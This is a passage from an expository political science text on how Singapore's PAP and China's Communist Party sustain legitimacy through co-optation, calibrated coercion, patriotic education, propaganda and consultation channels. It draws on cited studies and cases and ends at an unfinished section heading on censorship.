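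Recruitment helps the government manage military officers as well as the opposition. George (2005) noted in *Calibrated coercion and the maintenance of hegemony in Singapore* that Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong and two members of his cabinet had come from high military posts, while the armed forces changed their chiefs every few years, too often for any of them to build a following. Ambitious generals therefore have a better route to power through political office than through a coup.

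This is co-optation, because people able enough to lead an opposition party get early offers from the PAP, which always wins. A sensible government would also hire this way, and the two look the same from outside. Either way, the opposition is weakened, since voters reward the party whose candidates seem more credible. But the PAP does not get everyone. Harpreet Singh, a senior counsel (a title for leading barristers), stood for the Workers' Party in 2025.

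The People's Association, a state body founded in 1960 and chaired by the prime minister, ties local volunteers to the government. It runs community clubs and residents' committees across the island and appoints advisers to them in each constituency. The advisers are PAP members of Parliament or, where the opposition won, other PAP figures. The government says that advisers have to help carry out its programmes, which it can't expect an opposition member to do. In a constituency held by the Workers' Party, the party's MP therefore runs the estate's lifts and drains through the town council, while a PAP rival opens community events.

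The nominated members of Parliament scheme, which began in 1990, is for people who want a say in Parliament without joining a party. A parliamentary committee chooses up to nine members from fields such as business, the unions, universities and the arts, for terms of two and a half years. They can speak and propose laws, but they cannot vote on constitutional amendments, public money or a motion of no confidence. One early member, the law professor Walter Woon, got a law passed in 1995 that lets elderly parents claim support from their children. But the scheme also gives critics less reason to help opposition parties win elections, because they can sit in Parliament without fighting one.

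### Calibrated coercion

The PAP has also used hard repression. The police detained one opponent, Chia Thye Poh, for more than 25 years without trial, and in 1987 they detained 22 people over an alleged Marxist conspiracy. The law that allows such detention remains in force, but according to Cherian George, a Singaporean journalist turned media scholar, the government now uses its strongest tools less readily. He calls the newer method calibrated coercion. *Consolidating authoritarian rule*, his 2007 journal article, defines it as repressing challengers with as little political damage to the government as possible.

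His main example is the press. In May 1971 the government detained four executives of the Chinese-language *Nanyang Siang Pau*, accused the English-language *Eastern Sun* of taking communist money, and withdrew the licence of the *Singapore Herald*. Lee Kuan Yew called all three papers "black operations" against national security. The government won, but *Nanyang* went on attacking the arrests in print, students and other educated Singaporeans raised money to save the *Herald*, and some foreign businessmen worried about a government that shut down companies.

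The press law of 1974 made such fights unnecessary. It required newspaper companies to list on the stock exchange, and a 1977 amendment capped each ordinary shareholder at 3 per cent, so no press baron could own a paper again. The 1974 law also created management shares, which carry 200 times the votes of ordinary shares, and the government decided who could hold them. They went to banks and other establishment firms, which had business reasons to prefer stability. Newspapers stayed private and profitable, journalists learned where the limits were, and readers blamed editors for dull papers. JMSC's *Bringing the buzz back to business news* (2013) summarises George's point that shareholders' desire for profit served the government's need for control.

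The commercial part of this arrangement has since failed. In 2021 the main newspaper company, short of advertising, moved its papers into a not-for-profit body. A former cabinet minister became the new body's chairman, and the government promised it up to S$180 million a year. The newspapers now depend on the state more directly than the 1974 law provided for.

The main legal tool against individual critics has been the defamation suit. PAP leaders who say that a critic has falsely accused them of dishonesty sue in their own names, and they reliably win. Opposition politicians J.B. Jeyaretnam and Chee Soon Juan both went bankrupt after failing to pay damages, and an undischarged bankrupt cannot sit in Parliament. In 2021 a court ordered the blogger Leong Sze Hian to pay Lee Hsien Loong S$133,000 for sharing an article on Facebook. Ministers say that leaders who claim to be clean have to answer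 accusations of corruption, and that a court gives the accuser a chance to prove them. Critics reply that damages this large deter people from saying true things they can't prove. Because the suits are private, the government publishes no count of them as it does for its newer laws.

### The laws on falsehoods and foreign interference

The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) came into force in October 2019. Any minister can use it against a false statement of fact if the minister considers it in the public interest to do so. The usual order is a correction direction, which lets the original post stay up but requires the author to attach a notice saying that the statement is false and linking to the government's version. Someone who objects must first ask the minister to cancel the order and can then appeal to the High Court.

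The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) counts 92 cases, in which the government had used these powers:

| Power | What it requires | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | Author attaches a notice | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | Platform shows a notice to those who saw the post | 39 |
| General correction direction | Platforms or news media carry a correction to all users | 5 |
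| Stop communication direction | Author stops spreading the statement | 0 |
| Disabling direction | Platform blocks the post in Singapore | 0 |
| Account restriction direction | Platform shuts out fake accounts or bots | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers block a site | 5 |
| Access disabling order | Platform blocks a page that broke the rules for repeat offenders | 3 |
| Declared online location | Repeat offender carries a warning and cannot earn money | 27 |

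This fits George's account well. Ministers have never ordered an author to take down a falsehood, and they add fewer than one case a month. It also shows the limits loosening, because in 2005 he could still write that the government had not blocked a single political site.

In *Five years of Pofma*, an article for *The Straits Times*, Goh (2024) reviewed the first 163 orders under Singapore's online falsehoods law. Forty-four concerned Covid-19, and another 11 concerned Ridout Road, where two ministers had rented state-owned bungalows. Officials issued 20 correction directions during the 2020 election campaign. The three most frequent recipients were an exiled blogger, The Online Citizen's team and the leader of a small opposition party, who received 60 orders between them. Carol Soon, a researcher Goh interviewed, said that many false statements circulate online but the government generally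 acts against prominent politicians and activists. That could mean that the government targets critics, or that it targets falsehoods with a large audience.

Ministers defend the law by pointing to its results. NTU (2021) reports one minister's claim that swift action against pandemic falsehoods had helped build trust in vaccines and get 94 per cent of eligible people fully vaccinated. Courts have mostly sided with the government. Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* reports that eight recipients whose applications had failed appealed to the High Court. The courts dismissed six appeals, one appellant withdrew, and the Singapore Democratic Party won in part. In the party's case, the Court of Appeal also ruled that the person who made the statement must show it is true.

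A low number of cases is hard to interpret, because a law that frightened everyone into silence would produce none. Alton Chua, a professor of information studies, told Goh that the government had used the law in a calibrated way, but that he could not tell whether it had spared academics or whether they were censoring themselves.

Refusing to comply with a law makes the force behind it visible. On 7 October 2026 the activist Kokila Annamalai went on trial for allegedly defying a correction direction about her posts on the death penalty. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) called it the first such trial. The Straits Times' *Activist Kokila Annamalai on trial for alleged failure to comply* (2026) reports that prosecutors said she could have appealed and chose to disobey. Her lawyers said the law does not cover honest opinions or entitle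 the government to put a 330-word essay on her page. George had observed Chee Soon Juan use the same tactic when he went to prison rather than pay a fine for speaking in public without a permit. His imprisonment caused limited outrage, but the discussion that followed led the government to relax its rules for indoor talks.

The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, passed in October 2021, has produced even fewer cases. It lets the government order platforms to block hostile foreign campaigns, and in July 2024 ministers used it against 95 accounts linked to an exiled Chinese businessman. It also lets officials designate "politically significant persons", who must disclose large donations and foreign ties. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *PSP Designations* (2025) lists eight. Two are human rights groups, Think Centre and MARUAH, and one is the National Trades Union Congress, a union federation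 with close ties to the PAP. The other five are individuals, four of whom the ministry designated because they had declared memberships in foreign political bodies. The government has therefore applied the law to an ally as well as to critics, though disclosure is a heavier burden for a small rights group than for a national federation.

### The Pritam Singh case

In August 2021 Raeesah Khan, a Workers' Party MP, falsely told Parliament that she had accompanied a sexual assault victim to a police station and that officers there had treated the woman badly. She admitted the lie that November. Parliament's Committee of Privileges, on which the PAP had a large majority, found that her party leader, Pritam Singh, had guided her to keep up the story. Singh told the committee that he had wanted her to correct it. Parliament referred him to prosecutors, who charged him with lying to the committee.

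The Business Times' *Pritam Singh removed as Leader of the Opposition with immediate effect* (2026) reports that a court convicted Singh on two charges on 17 February 2025 and fined him S$7,000 on each. Both fines were below the S$10,000 for a single offence that would have cost him his seat, so he could lead his party into the May election. The High Court dismissed his appeal on 4 December. On 14 January 2026 Parliament debated his conduct and declared him unsuitable as Leader of the Opposition, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong removed him the next day. The previous prime minister had created the official post in 2020, with extra staff and speaking time.

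Wong argued that Singh could hold his own opinion, but that an impartial court had found him guilty and Parliament had to give full effect to the court's decision to protect the rule of law. He invited the Workers' Party to nominate someone else, but the party declined and the post stayed vacant. When Parliament next sat, a PAP deputy speaker took Singh's old seat opposite the prime minister, according to the Malay Mail (2026).

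Singh accepts the judgment but says that his conscience is clear, and Harpreet Singh has praised his calm under "sustained political pressure". The stronger objection is that PAP politicians dominated the committee that accused him and the Parliament that referred him for prosecution and later declared him unfit, and that the prime minister, who heads a PAP cabinet, then dismissed him as Leader of the Opposition. In Britain, the source of Singapore's parliamentary system, the leader of the largest opposition party holds that post by right, and the prime minister cannot remove him.

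The case had some basis, however, since a disciplinary panel of Singh's own Workers' Party found that he had broken two articles of its constitution, and the party formally reprimanded him. Ng, Tham and Yap (2026) report in *Pritam Singh re-elected, cementing his position as Workers’ Party chief* that 25 unhappy cadres, members who can vote on the leadership, had forced a special meeting. On 28 June 2026, according to party sources, about 80 per cent of just over a hundred cadres backed him in a secret ballot, and he then kept his post unopposed. The ballot shows that his party stood by him, but it is little evidence of public opinion. Eleven weeks after his conviction, voters had let the party keep all ten of its elected seats.

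The affair is consistent with calibrated coercion, but also with a government simply enforcing the rules against lying to Parliament. Nobody went to prison, each step followed a procedure, and Singh kept his seat and his party, though he lost status and spent several years defending himself. The fines are not a sign of leniency, because S$7,000 was the maximum for each charge.

### Why mild coercion suits a government that relies on results

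George's explanation starts with the outrage people feel when a government uses violence against an opponent. Higher incomes don't remove that grievance. Lee Kuan Yew seems to have understood this. When Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, fell out with his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, the police arrested Anwar under a security law and beat him in custody, which set off large protests. Lee later said he had told Mahathir it should have been "a straight-forward criminal charge".

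Mild coercion also keeps force out of sight, so stability appears to reflect public approval of the government's record, and the PAP gets full credit for its results. This misleads outsiders who try to measure performance legitimacy. A government that relies on growth for legitimacy also needs investors, and the PAP alarmed them in 1971 when it closed newspapers by force.

Prosperity in turn makes it easier for the government to be mild, because low unemployment and rising incomes reduce the divisions that lead to violent protest, leaving the police less to put down. Gerschewski (2023), in *Empirical Explorations*, takes Singapore as the typical case of a regime that keeps its people out of politics, in contrast to North Korea, which forces them to take part. George doubts that many governments could copy Singapore. They would need firm control of the police and army, which is easier on a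 small island, and leaders who expect to be in power long enough to care about the consequences of brutality.

George calls calibrated coercion necessary but not sufficient for the PAP's dominance. His evidence supports the weaker claim that it does the government less political damage than open force. The PAP has always used one or the other, so it is impossible to tell from Singapore alone whether its record would keep it in office without lawsuits against critics and supervision of newspapers. George also warned that future leaders would inherit the same powers but might lack the judgement to use them sparingly.

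## Nationalism and Party ideology in China

The Shared Values that Singapore's Parliament adopted in 1991 did not mention the governing party, whereas China's Communist Party was preparing a national story around the same time that put the Party at the centre.

In the spring of 1989, students and workers filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing, demanding a freer press and action against corruption and inflation. On the night of 3 June the army forced its way into the city centre and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. A few days later Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, defended the economic reforms but told army commanders that the leadership's worst mistake of the past ten years had been in education, above all political education.

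The official growth rate fell from 11 per cent in 1988 to about 4 per cent in 1989 and 1990, but by 1992 it was above 14 per cent. The Party issued its main programme for patriotic education in August 1994, when the economy was growing by 13 per cent a year, so slow growth does not explain the programme.

The Party's old reason for ruling, to build communism, made little sense in a country full of private factories, and the Soviet Union had just collapsed. *The “Singapore model” and China's Neo-Authoritarian Dream* (Ortmann and Thompson, 2018) describes how some conservative intellectuals looked to Singapore for a new one. Singapore seemed to prove that a country could become rich and well run under one dominant party. A Chinese database of academic journals holds only 230 articles from before 1992 that use the word "Singapore", but more than 1,800 from each year since 2006. Singapore's example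 could reassure officials and scholars, but the Party turned to nationalism to win over the general public.

### Humiliation and rejuvenation

School history had centred on class struggle, with landlords and the rival Nationalist Party as the main villains. The 1994 programme made foreign invaders the main villains instead. In this version, foreign powers humiliated China for a century after the Opium War of 1840, seizing territory and forcing unequal treaties on it. It presents Japan's invasion as the worst attack, and the Communist Party as having ended the humiliation in 1949 and now leading the nation to its "great rejuvenation". The authorities rewrote lessons, built museums and named a hundred historic sites as bases for patriotic education.

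The story makes Party rule a matter of national survival. If China suffered because it was weak and divided, anyone who wants a second party is risking another invasion. The story also presents economic growth as part of the country's recovery, with each new railway a step in it. But it leaves out a good deal, including that Nationalist armies did most of the fighting against Japan and that the Party's own policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese people between 1959 and 1961.

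The China Story's *The Changing ‘Dream’ in the Classroom* argues that courses in literary Chinese can affect pupils even more than history classes, because the political message sits inside inspiring stories from a heritage they are proud of.

Xi Jinping made rejuvenation his main slogan when he became Party leader in 2012, calling it the "China dream". Ortmann and Thompson connect the slogan to a slowing economy and a search for new forms of legitimacy. The Patriotic Education Law, in force since 1 January 2024, requires parents to teach their children to love the country and also gives duties to employers and religious groups. The required content includes Xi Jinping Thought, the history of the Party and national security. The law ties love of the country to love of the Party and of socialism. Tsang and Cheung, who studied Xi's speeches and writings, call this a "party-centric nationalism".

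### Growth or ideology

Many observers still think that the Party's legitimacy rests mainly on growth. *Political Legitimacy and the People's Liberation Army*, from the American research organisation RAND, sets out the usual history. By the late 1970s the Party had used up the prestige of its revolution through a series of disasters, and Deng began to replace it with "economic prosperity legitimacy". Hundreds of millions of people then escaped poverty. The protests of 1989 also fit this account, since they came when prices were rising by nearly a fifth a year. On this view, patriotic education would be a precaution that the Party might never have needed.

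Holbig and Gilley (2010) argue in *In Search of Legitimacy in Post-revolutionary China* that growth is only one of the Party's claims to legitimacy. They traced changes in the writing of China's elite during the reform period and found appeals to economic performance, nationalism, ideology, culture, governance and democracy. Over time the emphasis moved from growth and nationalism towards ideology and institutions. For instance, Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, promised a "harmonious society", partly in response to the inequality that rapid growth had produced.

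In a separate study of the debate among Chinese intellectuals and officials, Gilley and Holbig found that ideology remained a leading proposal for keeping the Party legitimate, alongside better institutions and social justice. Few proposed liberalism, but it remained a potent criticism of the regime. The study is good evidence that people close to power did not trust growth to be enough, though it is weak evidence about public opinion, which it did not measure.

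Growth has many causes, but the Party uses official ideology to teach people to thank it for growth. Some of what looks like performance legitimacy may therefore depend on ideology.

The Party has stayed firmly in power while official growth fell from 14 per cent in 2007 to about 5 per cent in the mid-2020s. This suggests that it can survive slower growth, but whether it could survive with no growth is still untested. At 5 per cent an economy still doubles in about fourteen years, and China has not reported a year of shrinking output since 1976.

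*Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) questions whether China's rulers still think they need good performance to survive politically. It traces Xi's policies to a conservative coalition that brought him to power and was motivated by faith in Maoism or fear of losing control. If faith is the main motive, Party leaders teach ideology because they believe it, and would do so however fast the economy grew.

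### What new textbooks changed

To test whether official ideology persuades people, researchers need to compare groups that received different amounts of it for reasons unrelated to their opinions. China's government accidentally made this possible when it replaced high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, moving from province to province as each finished training its teachers. Students who entered high school in the year their province made the change studied the new books for three years, while those one year ahead kept the old ones. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing to measure how the new books affected students' opinions.

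Suppose that trust in officials, on a five-point scale, is 0.3 points higher in one year group than in the year group before it, in a province that changed books between them. In a province that did not change books, the same two year groups differ by 0.1. The estimated effect of the new books is the remaining 0.2. With many provinces and year groups, the calculation becomes

*opinion = province effect + year-group effect + β × new textbooks + chance*

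where β is the average change due to the new books. Lasting differences between provinces cancel out, and so do changes that affect a whole generation. A local event, such as an earthquake, could mislead the researchers only if it affected one year group quite differently from the next.

In 2013 nearly 2,000 undergraduates from 29 provinces answered an online survey at Peking University, one of China's best. About 94 per cent picked out the textbook cover that the researchers had predicted. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They also had more doubts about unrestricted democracy and free markets. These opinions moved by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, which is modest for any one student but large compared with the effects researchers usually find for television. The share giving local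 government four out of five for trust rose by nearly 12 percentage points. Trust in banks, foreign investors and private organisations did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting in general.

The students had read mostly about how China is governed. In a new section, they read that the government's authority comes from ruling by law and protecting people's rights. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. Students also learned that political participation is "orderly" when it takes place under the Party's leadership. The new books claimed procedural legitimacy for the government, and the students seem to have accepted much of that claim.

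The books had less effect on nationalism. Students placed themselves slightly closer to "Chinese" and further from "world citizen", but the change was too small to rule out chance. This does not mean patriotic education fails, because both groups had grown up with the campaign of the 1990s and the study measured national identity with a single question.

Students may also have learned which survey answers were safe. Cantoni and colleagues avoided taboo subjects, and the answers don't look recited, since 65 per cent of students rated local government three out of five or lower. Behaviour is a harder test of whether their views had changed, and there the evidence is mixed. Students who had used the new books invested less in stocks and bonds, as people wary of markets might, but their political activity did not change significantly.

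The researchers point out that undergraduates have few chances to act politically. In the Asian Barometer Survey, they found that educated Chinese adults who trust local officials more are less likely to demonstrate or refuse to pay taxes. If the same link holds for the students, the new books would make them 15 to 20 per cent less likely to do either. That assumption is very uncertain, because people who trust officials more may differ from others in many ways.

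Fewer than one in five students answered the online survey. A team later gave a paper version to 347 students who had not answered it, and the results pointed in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. Peking University students are also unusual, and it is unclear whether other students would be easier or harder to persuade. Students at Peking University learn their textbooks better than most, which might make them easier to persuade, but they have a reputation for being more liberal, which might make them harder to persuade.

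### Publicising results abroad

The Party also presents its record to foreigners, which makes it possible to study how much the presentation matters. The political scientist Daniel Mattingly and five co-authors ran an experiment in 19 countries on six continents, which they published as *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025). They first collected nearly 20,000 video segments from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, so that the clips they chose would be typical. According to SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, 6,276 people then watched two short videos each. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

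- two Chinese government videos, one on the political system and one on the economy
- two American government videos on the same subjects
- one video from each government
- two nature films, for comparison

Among people who saw the nature films, 16 per cent preferred China's political model to the American one for their own country, compared with 54 per cent of those who saw the Chinese videos. American videos raised support for the American model by only 8 percentage points, partly because that support was already high. When people saw one video from each side, support for China's model still rose by 6 points.

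The published abstract describes the change in milder terms: the average person moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Both descriptions can be true, because a small shift moves many people across the middle of a scale if they start close to it.

The Chinese videos worked by convincing viewers that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. They were much less effective at convincing them that China is democratic. So viewers who cared about results changed their minds about the government after a few minutes of video, even though its results had not changed.

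Foreign audiences knew little to begin with, though. Mazzocco (2023) reports in *Chinese State Media Abroad* that 43 per cent of the comparison group already believed China had a democratic political system. A Chinese worker who has lived under the Party for forty years knows far more about its record and would presumably be harder to persuade with a video. One advantage of studying foreigners is that they can criticise China's government to an interviewer without risk.

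The effect also depends on the audience and the messenger. People in Africa and Latin America were the most willing to prefer China's model, and Europeans and North Americans the least. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of the TikTok app and used it to show real videos to more than 8,500 Americans. Clips from Chinese state media made viewers like China less, while clips from independent influencers who praise China made them like it more. The most effective influencer clips were generally about how advanced China's economy is.

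### What nationalism costs

Nationalist messages in China seem to increase hostility to foreigners more than approval of the government. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, showed more than 6,800 people in China real clips from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and some of that hostility lasted for up to a week. The clips did not change what viewers thought of the government's performance or how willing they said they were to protest against it.

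Nationalist anger can be hard for the Party to control. On 4 May 1919 students in Beijing protested against a peace treaty that gave Japan the former German rights in Shandong province, and attacked the home of an official they blamed for it. The Party celebrates that protest as part of its own origins, so its leaders know how quickly anger at foreigners can become anger at a government that gives way to them. In September 2012, after Japan bought islands that China claims, crowds smashed Japanese shops and cars across the country, and police in Shenzhen used tear gas on thousands of demonstrators. Before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, a well-known Chinese commentator suggested shooting down her plane. When it landed safely, many nationalists complained online that their government looked weak. Censors could remove these posts,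 but the Party had spent thirty years teaching the nationalism behind them.

Nationalism can also damage the economy. In 2024 attackers stabbed Japanese children in two Chinese cities, killing a ten-year-old boy in Shenzhen, and some Japanese firms offered to bring employees' families home. The police published no motive linking the attacks to propaganda, but Chinese internet companies removed anti-Japanese posts after the first attack. A government that relies on growth has good reason to keep foreign investors calm.

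The greatest danger of relying on nationalism may come from Taiwan. Zhao's warning about concrete promises does not seem to apply to national greatness, but it does apply to unification, because everyone would know whether it had happened. The Party has set no date for unification, but its leaders say that rejuvenation requires it and have promised rejuvenation by the middle of the century, which implies a deadline of about 2049. Xi has also said that the problem cannot be passed from one generation to the next for ever. He has made unification another result by which people can judge the Party, and trying to achieve it by force could wreck the economy on which the Party's other results depend.

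### Official claims in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 the Party promised to double the size of the economy and average incomes between 2010 and 2020. It has since avoided promises that are so easy to check. The five-year plan that began in 2021 was the first without a figure for average growth, and the proposals for 2026–2030, which the Party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025, have none either. They do include the goal of raising income per head to the level of a moderately developed country by 2035, along with large gains in technology, defence and international influence.

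The government still sets annual growth targets, but they are falling. In March 2025 it set a target of about 5 per cent, and in March 2026 one of 4.5 to 5 per cent, the lowest in more than thirty years. The defence budget grew by about 7 per cent in both years.

The government also published a white paper on national security in May 2025. It treats political security as the foundation of all other security. Political security means, above all, keeping the Party in power and the socialist system in place. A citizen who accepts this has a reason to support the Party even when growth slows, because the danger from abroad remains and may seem worse.

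Xi mixes these claims when he speaks to ordinary people, as in his New Year address for 2026. He said that the economy was about to reach 140 trillion yuan. He also spoke of technological advances, the military parade marking eighty years since Japan's defeat, and a new official day commemorating Taiwan's return from Japanese rule in 1945.

The Party therefore now claims legitimacy from security and national strength as well as from economic growth, and economic development remains the central task in the October 2025 proposals. It has also changed which kind of growth it celebrates. Advanced chips and ships count as both economic success and national power, even in a year when house prices fall and graduates cannot find work.

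Slower growth is one plausible reason for the change, but the timing allows for others. Xi announced his broad doctrine of national security in 2014, when the economy was still growing by more than 7 per cent, and American tariffs and limits on chip exports have since given China's leaders real grounds to worry about security. The documents would probably look much the same whether the Party was preparing for a weaker economy or a more hostile United States.

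The Party has also been unwilling to give up its annual growth target, the promise that is easiest to break. It dropped the target in 2020, when the pandemic made forecasting impossible, but restored it the following year. In 2022 the target was about 5.5 per cent and the economy grew by 3 per cent. Protests broke out that November, but they were over the lockdowns that had helped to cause the slowdown, so it is hard to say how much the missed target mattered. The government announced a new target four months later.

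## Consultation, co-optation and coercion in China

The Communist Party uses textbooks and museums to explain why it should rule, but it learns very little from them about what the public thinks. Singapore's governing party gets some of that information from elections and from its members' weekly sessions with residents. The Communist Party does not allow competitive national elections, so it collects complaints in other ways. It also gives influential people a stake in the system, and it watches and punishes those it distrusts. In much of this, the state invites people to complain as individuals but punishes them for organising.

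### Why the Party turned down Singapore's elections

On his tour of southern China in 1992, Deng Xiaoping praised the "strict management" of Singapore's leaders and said that China should learn from them and do better. Ortmann and Thompson (2016), in *China and the "Singapore Model"*, count more than 22,000 Chinese officials who had travelled to Singapore since 1990 to see how it was run. Another article with the same main title, on mid-level officials, puts the number at over 50,000 since 1992. One of Singapore's universities runs a course for them that people call the "mayors' class".

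Most of these visitors wanted to know how a rich country had avoided becoming a liberal democracy. Some Chinese observers were more interested in Singapore's elections, which they credited with strengthening the legitimacy of the governing party, the PAP, according to Thompson and Ortmann's *Mis-modelling Singapore*. Cai Dingjian, a constitutional scholar who had worked for China's national legislature, complained that his compatriots had overlooked or misread much of what they saw there. It is easy to see why such elections would attract a reformer inside a one-party state. The PAP had to defend its policies in public every few years and its officials were honest, yet it kept winning, which made elections of this kind look like a reform the Communist Party could survive.

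Leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have rejected multiparty competition. In 2011 Wu Bangguo, then head of the national legislature, said that parties taking turns in office could lead China into "an abyss of internal disorder". Xi Jinping has dismissed competitive elections and the separation of powers as "Western ideas".

China's leaders had practical reasons for caution about adopting Singapore-style elections. Singapore's People's Action Party (PAP) came to power through an election and never had to introduce competition after decades without it. The Soviet Communist Party did so in 1989, when voters rejected a number of its senior officials, and it lost power two years later. Taiwan's Nationalist Party allowed rivals and lost the presidency in 2000. A Chinese opposition could also campaign on the Great Leap Forward famine and Tiananmen, and the PAP has nothing comparable in its past.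 Even the PAP lost a group constituency in 2011, when Chinese interest in its methods was at its height.

China holds some elections. Villages began experimenting with competitive votes for their committees in 1987, but Ortmann and Thompson report vote-buying and other manipulation, and the Party never extended open competition to higher levels. Citizens also vote directly for deputies to county and township congresses, but Party officials control who gets on the ballot. Thompson and Ortmann judge that such limited voting is unlikely to win the Party any legitimacy.

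### Complaints instead of votes

The oldest substitute for elections is the petition. Since the 1950s, government offices have had departments for "letters and visits", where anyone can ask a higher official to correct a lower one. National rules require a group petitioning in person to send no more than five representatives. For years, superiors gave local governments lower ratings when their residents took petitions to Beijing. Some local officials responded by resolving the complaints, while others sent men to Beijing to catch the petitioners and take them home.

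Telephone hotlines are newer and work better. Most cities now use the number 12345. Since 2019 Beijing has passed each complaint directly to the neighbourhood government responsible for it and ranked those governments every month by how many callers they contacted, how many problems they solved and how satisfied the callers were. Local officials therefore face consequences for problems such as a broken lift, even though residents cannot vote them out.

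The government also asks for opinions before it decides. The legislature publishes draft laws for comment, and its drafts of the Civil Code, which it passed in 2020, drew about a million comments from some 425,000 people. Many asked for same-sex marriage. A spokesman acknowledged this, but the legislature did not legalize it. In 2025 a month-long online consultation on the next five-year plan collected more than three million suggestions. Officials often cite a village worker in Inner Mongolia who suggested, in a comment on an earlier plan, that neighbours could help care for the elderly. The idea ended up in the text.

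Since 2019 Xi has called this arrangement "whole-process people's democracy", claiming that democracy should include consultation, management and supervision all year round, and that Western voters have a say only on polling day. Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, rejects this. Her *Five takeaways from Beijing's largest annual political meetings* (2025) calls the National People's Congress, China's legislature, a performative rubber stamp for decisions that the Party, and increasingly Xi himself, has already made. The full congress has never rejected a bill. Zhao Leji's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026) begins its account of the legislature's year with the Party's Central Committee and "Comrade Xi Jinping at its core".

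Hart is right about who decides, but a channel that gives citizens no power can still be useful to them and to the government. In a 2013 survey of 29 provincial capitals, about a tenth of people had made a complaint or suggestion to their local government. Of those, 55 per cent said they had received help. Research in rural China also suggests that people whose requests succeed become more supportive of the regime. A government that claims legitimacy from results needs to know where it is failing to deliver, and hotlines provide this information through individual complaints, such as reports of broken lifts.

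### What makes a county answer

These channels work only if officials reply. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested what makes them do so. Most Chinese counties have a website with a forum where residents can write to the government, and staff often send the county's leaders weekly summaries of the complaints. The researchers wrote to every forum they could reach, in the name of an invented man asking for the county's help. He said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son had school fees to pay, and the neighbourhood committee had refused him Dibao, the minimum income benefit.

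Each county received one of four versions, which the researchers assigned at random. The plain version contained only the request, and each of the others added a short passage:

- a threat of collective action, in which the man said that people around him had the same problem and that, without help, they would "figure out what we can do together"
- a threat to report the problem to higher officials
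- a claim of loyalty, in which he said he was a long-standing Party member who had always followed its leadership

The percentages below come from China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, a summary of the experiment.

| Version of the letter | Any reply | Reply that the public could see | Reply with detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23.2% | 15.3% | 12.7% |
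| Threat of collective action | 30.8% | 23.3% | 18.6% |
| Threat to report upwards | 30.0% | 19.1% | 16.9% |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 26.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% |

These are shares of all 2,869 counties, including those without a working forum. In the 2,103 counties where the letter went through, 32 per cent answered the plain request. The threat of collective action added about 10 percentage points and the threat to report to higher authorities added about 8, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two. The claim of loyalty added 4 points, too few to rule out chance.

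County officials respond to pressure from below and from above. Claiming party membership did little to help the letter writer, but anyone can make that claim in a letter, and officials may not have believed him. Real insiders would probably telephone someone instead of writing.

A threat to organise could work even in a country that punishes organising because it was vague and came from someone who still wanted a private favour. A county official whose superiors will blame him for a protest has good reason to satisfy such a person before they talk to their neighbours. Officials were also more likely to answer these requests publicly, perhaps because the threat hinted that others were waiting. Chen and colleagues had not predicted the increase in public replies, so that result deserves less confidence than the main findings.

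Two thirds of the counties that received the plain letter ignored it. The experiment measured replies, and the researchers neither expected nor saw any county do more than write back. It also could not show what happens to a real person who carries out his threat.

### Seats for the successful

The Party keeps a closer hold on people with money or expertise by bringing them into the political system. It opened its membership to private business owners in the early 2000s and now has about 100 million members. Some of the most successful owners also get seats in the legislature or in the advisory body that meets alongside it. A speaker on *Two Sessions, Many Implications*, from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, estimated that more than 80 billionaires had seats at the annual session.

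In *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (2014), the political scientist Rory Truex studied listed Chinese companies whose chief executives became deputies in the National People's Congress of 2008 to 2012. He compared their performance before and after with that of similar companies whose executives did not become deputies. A seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's yearly returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin, which is 30 to 40 million yuan a year for a company with sales of a billion yuan.

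Truex found that companies with a seat in the National People's Congress gained mostly from reputation rather than from influence over policy. Banks, investors and local officials treat a seat as a sign that the company has powerful connections. The Party can therefore offer prestige without giving up control over decisions, and a legislature can be worth joining even if it has no power. CSIS's *The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance* argues that the congress had begun to gain some influence before Xi and has since lost it. If companies benefit mainly from reputation, the seats may have kept their value.

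The Party could have chosen executives whose companies were already about to do well, and comparing similar companies only partly deals with this. The government's huge stimulus programme, which began in late 2008, may also have favoured well-connected firms. Even so, the gain gives executives a reason to stay on good terms with the Party, which can take it away. In October 2020, Jack Ma, a Party member and the founder of the internet company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators. The authorities stopped his finance company's stock market listing, and he disappeared from public view for about three months.

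Ordinary citizens get some representation from the legislature too. Truex has also compared deputies' proposals with what citizens say they want and found a fair match. He later called this "representation within bounds", because deputies speak up about schools and pollution but avoid political reform.

### What the censors delete

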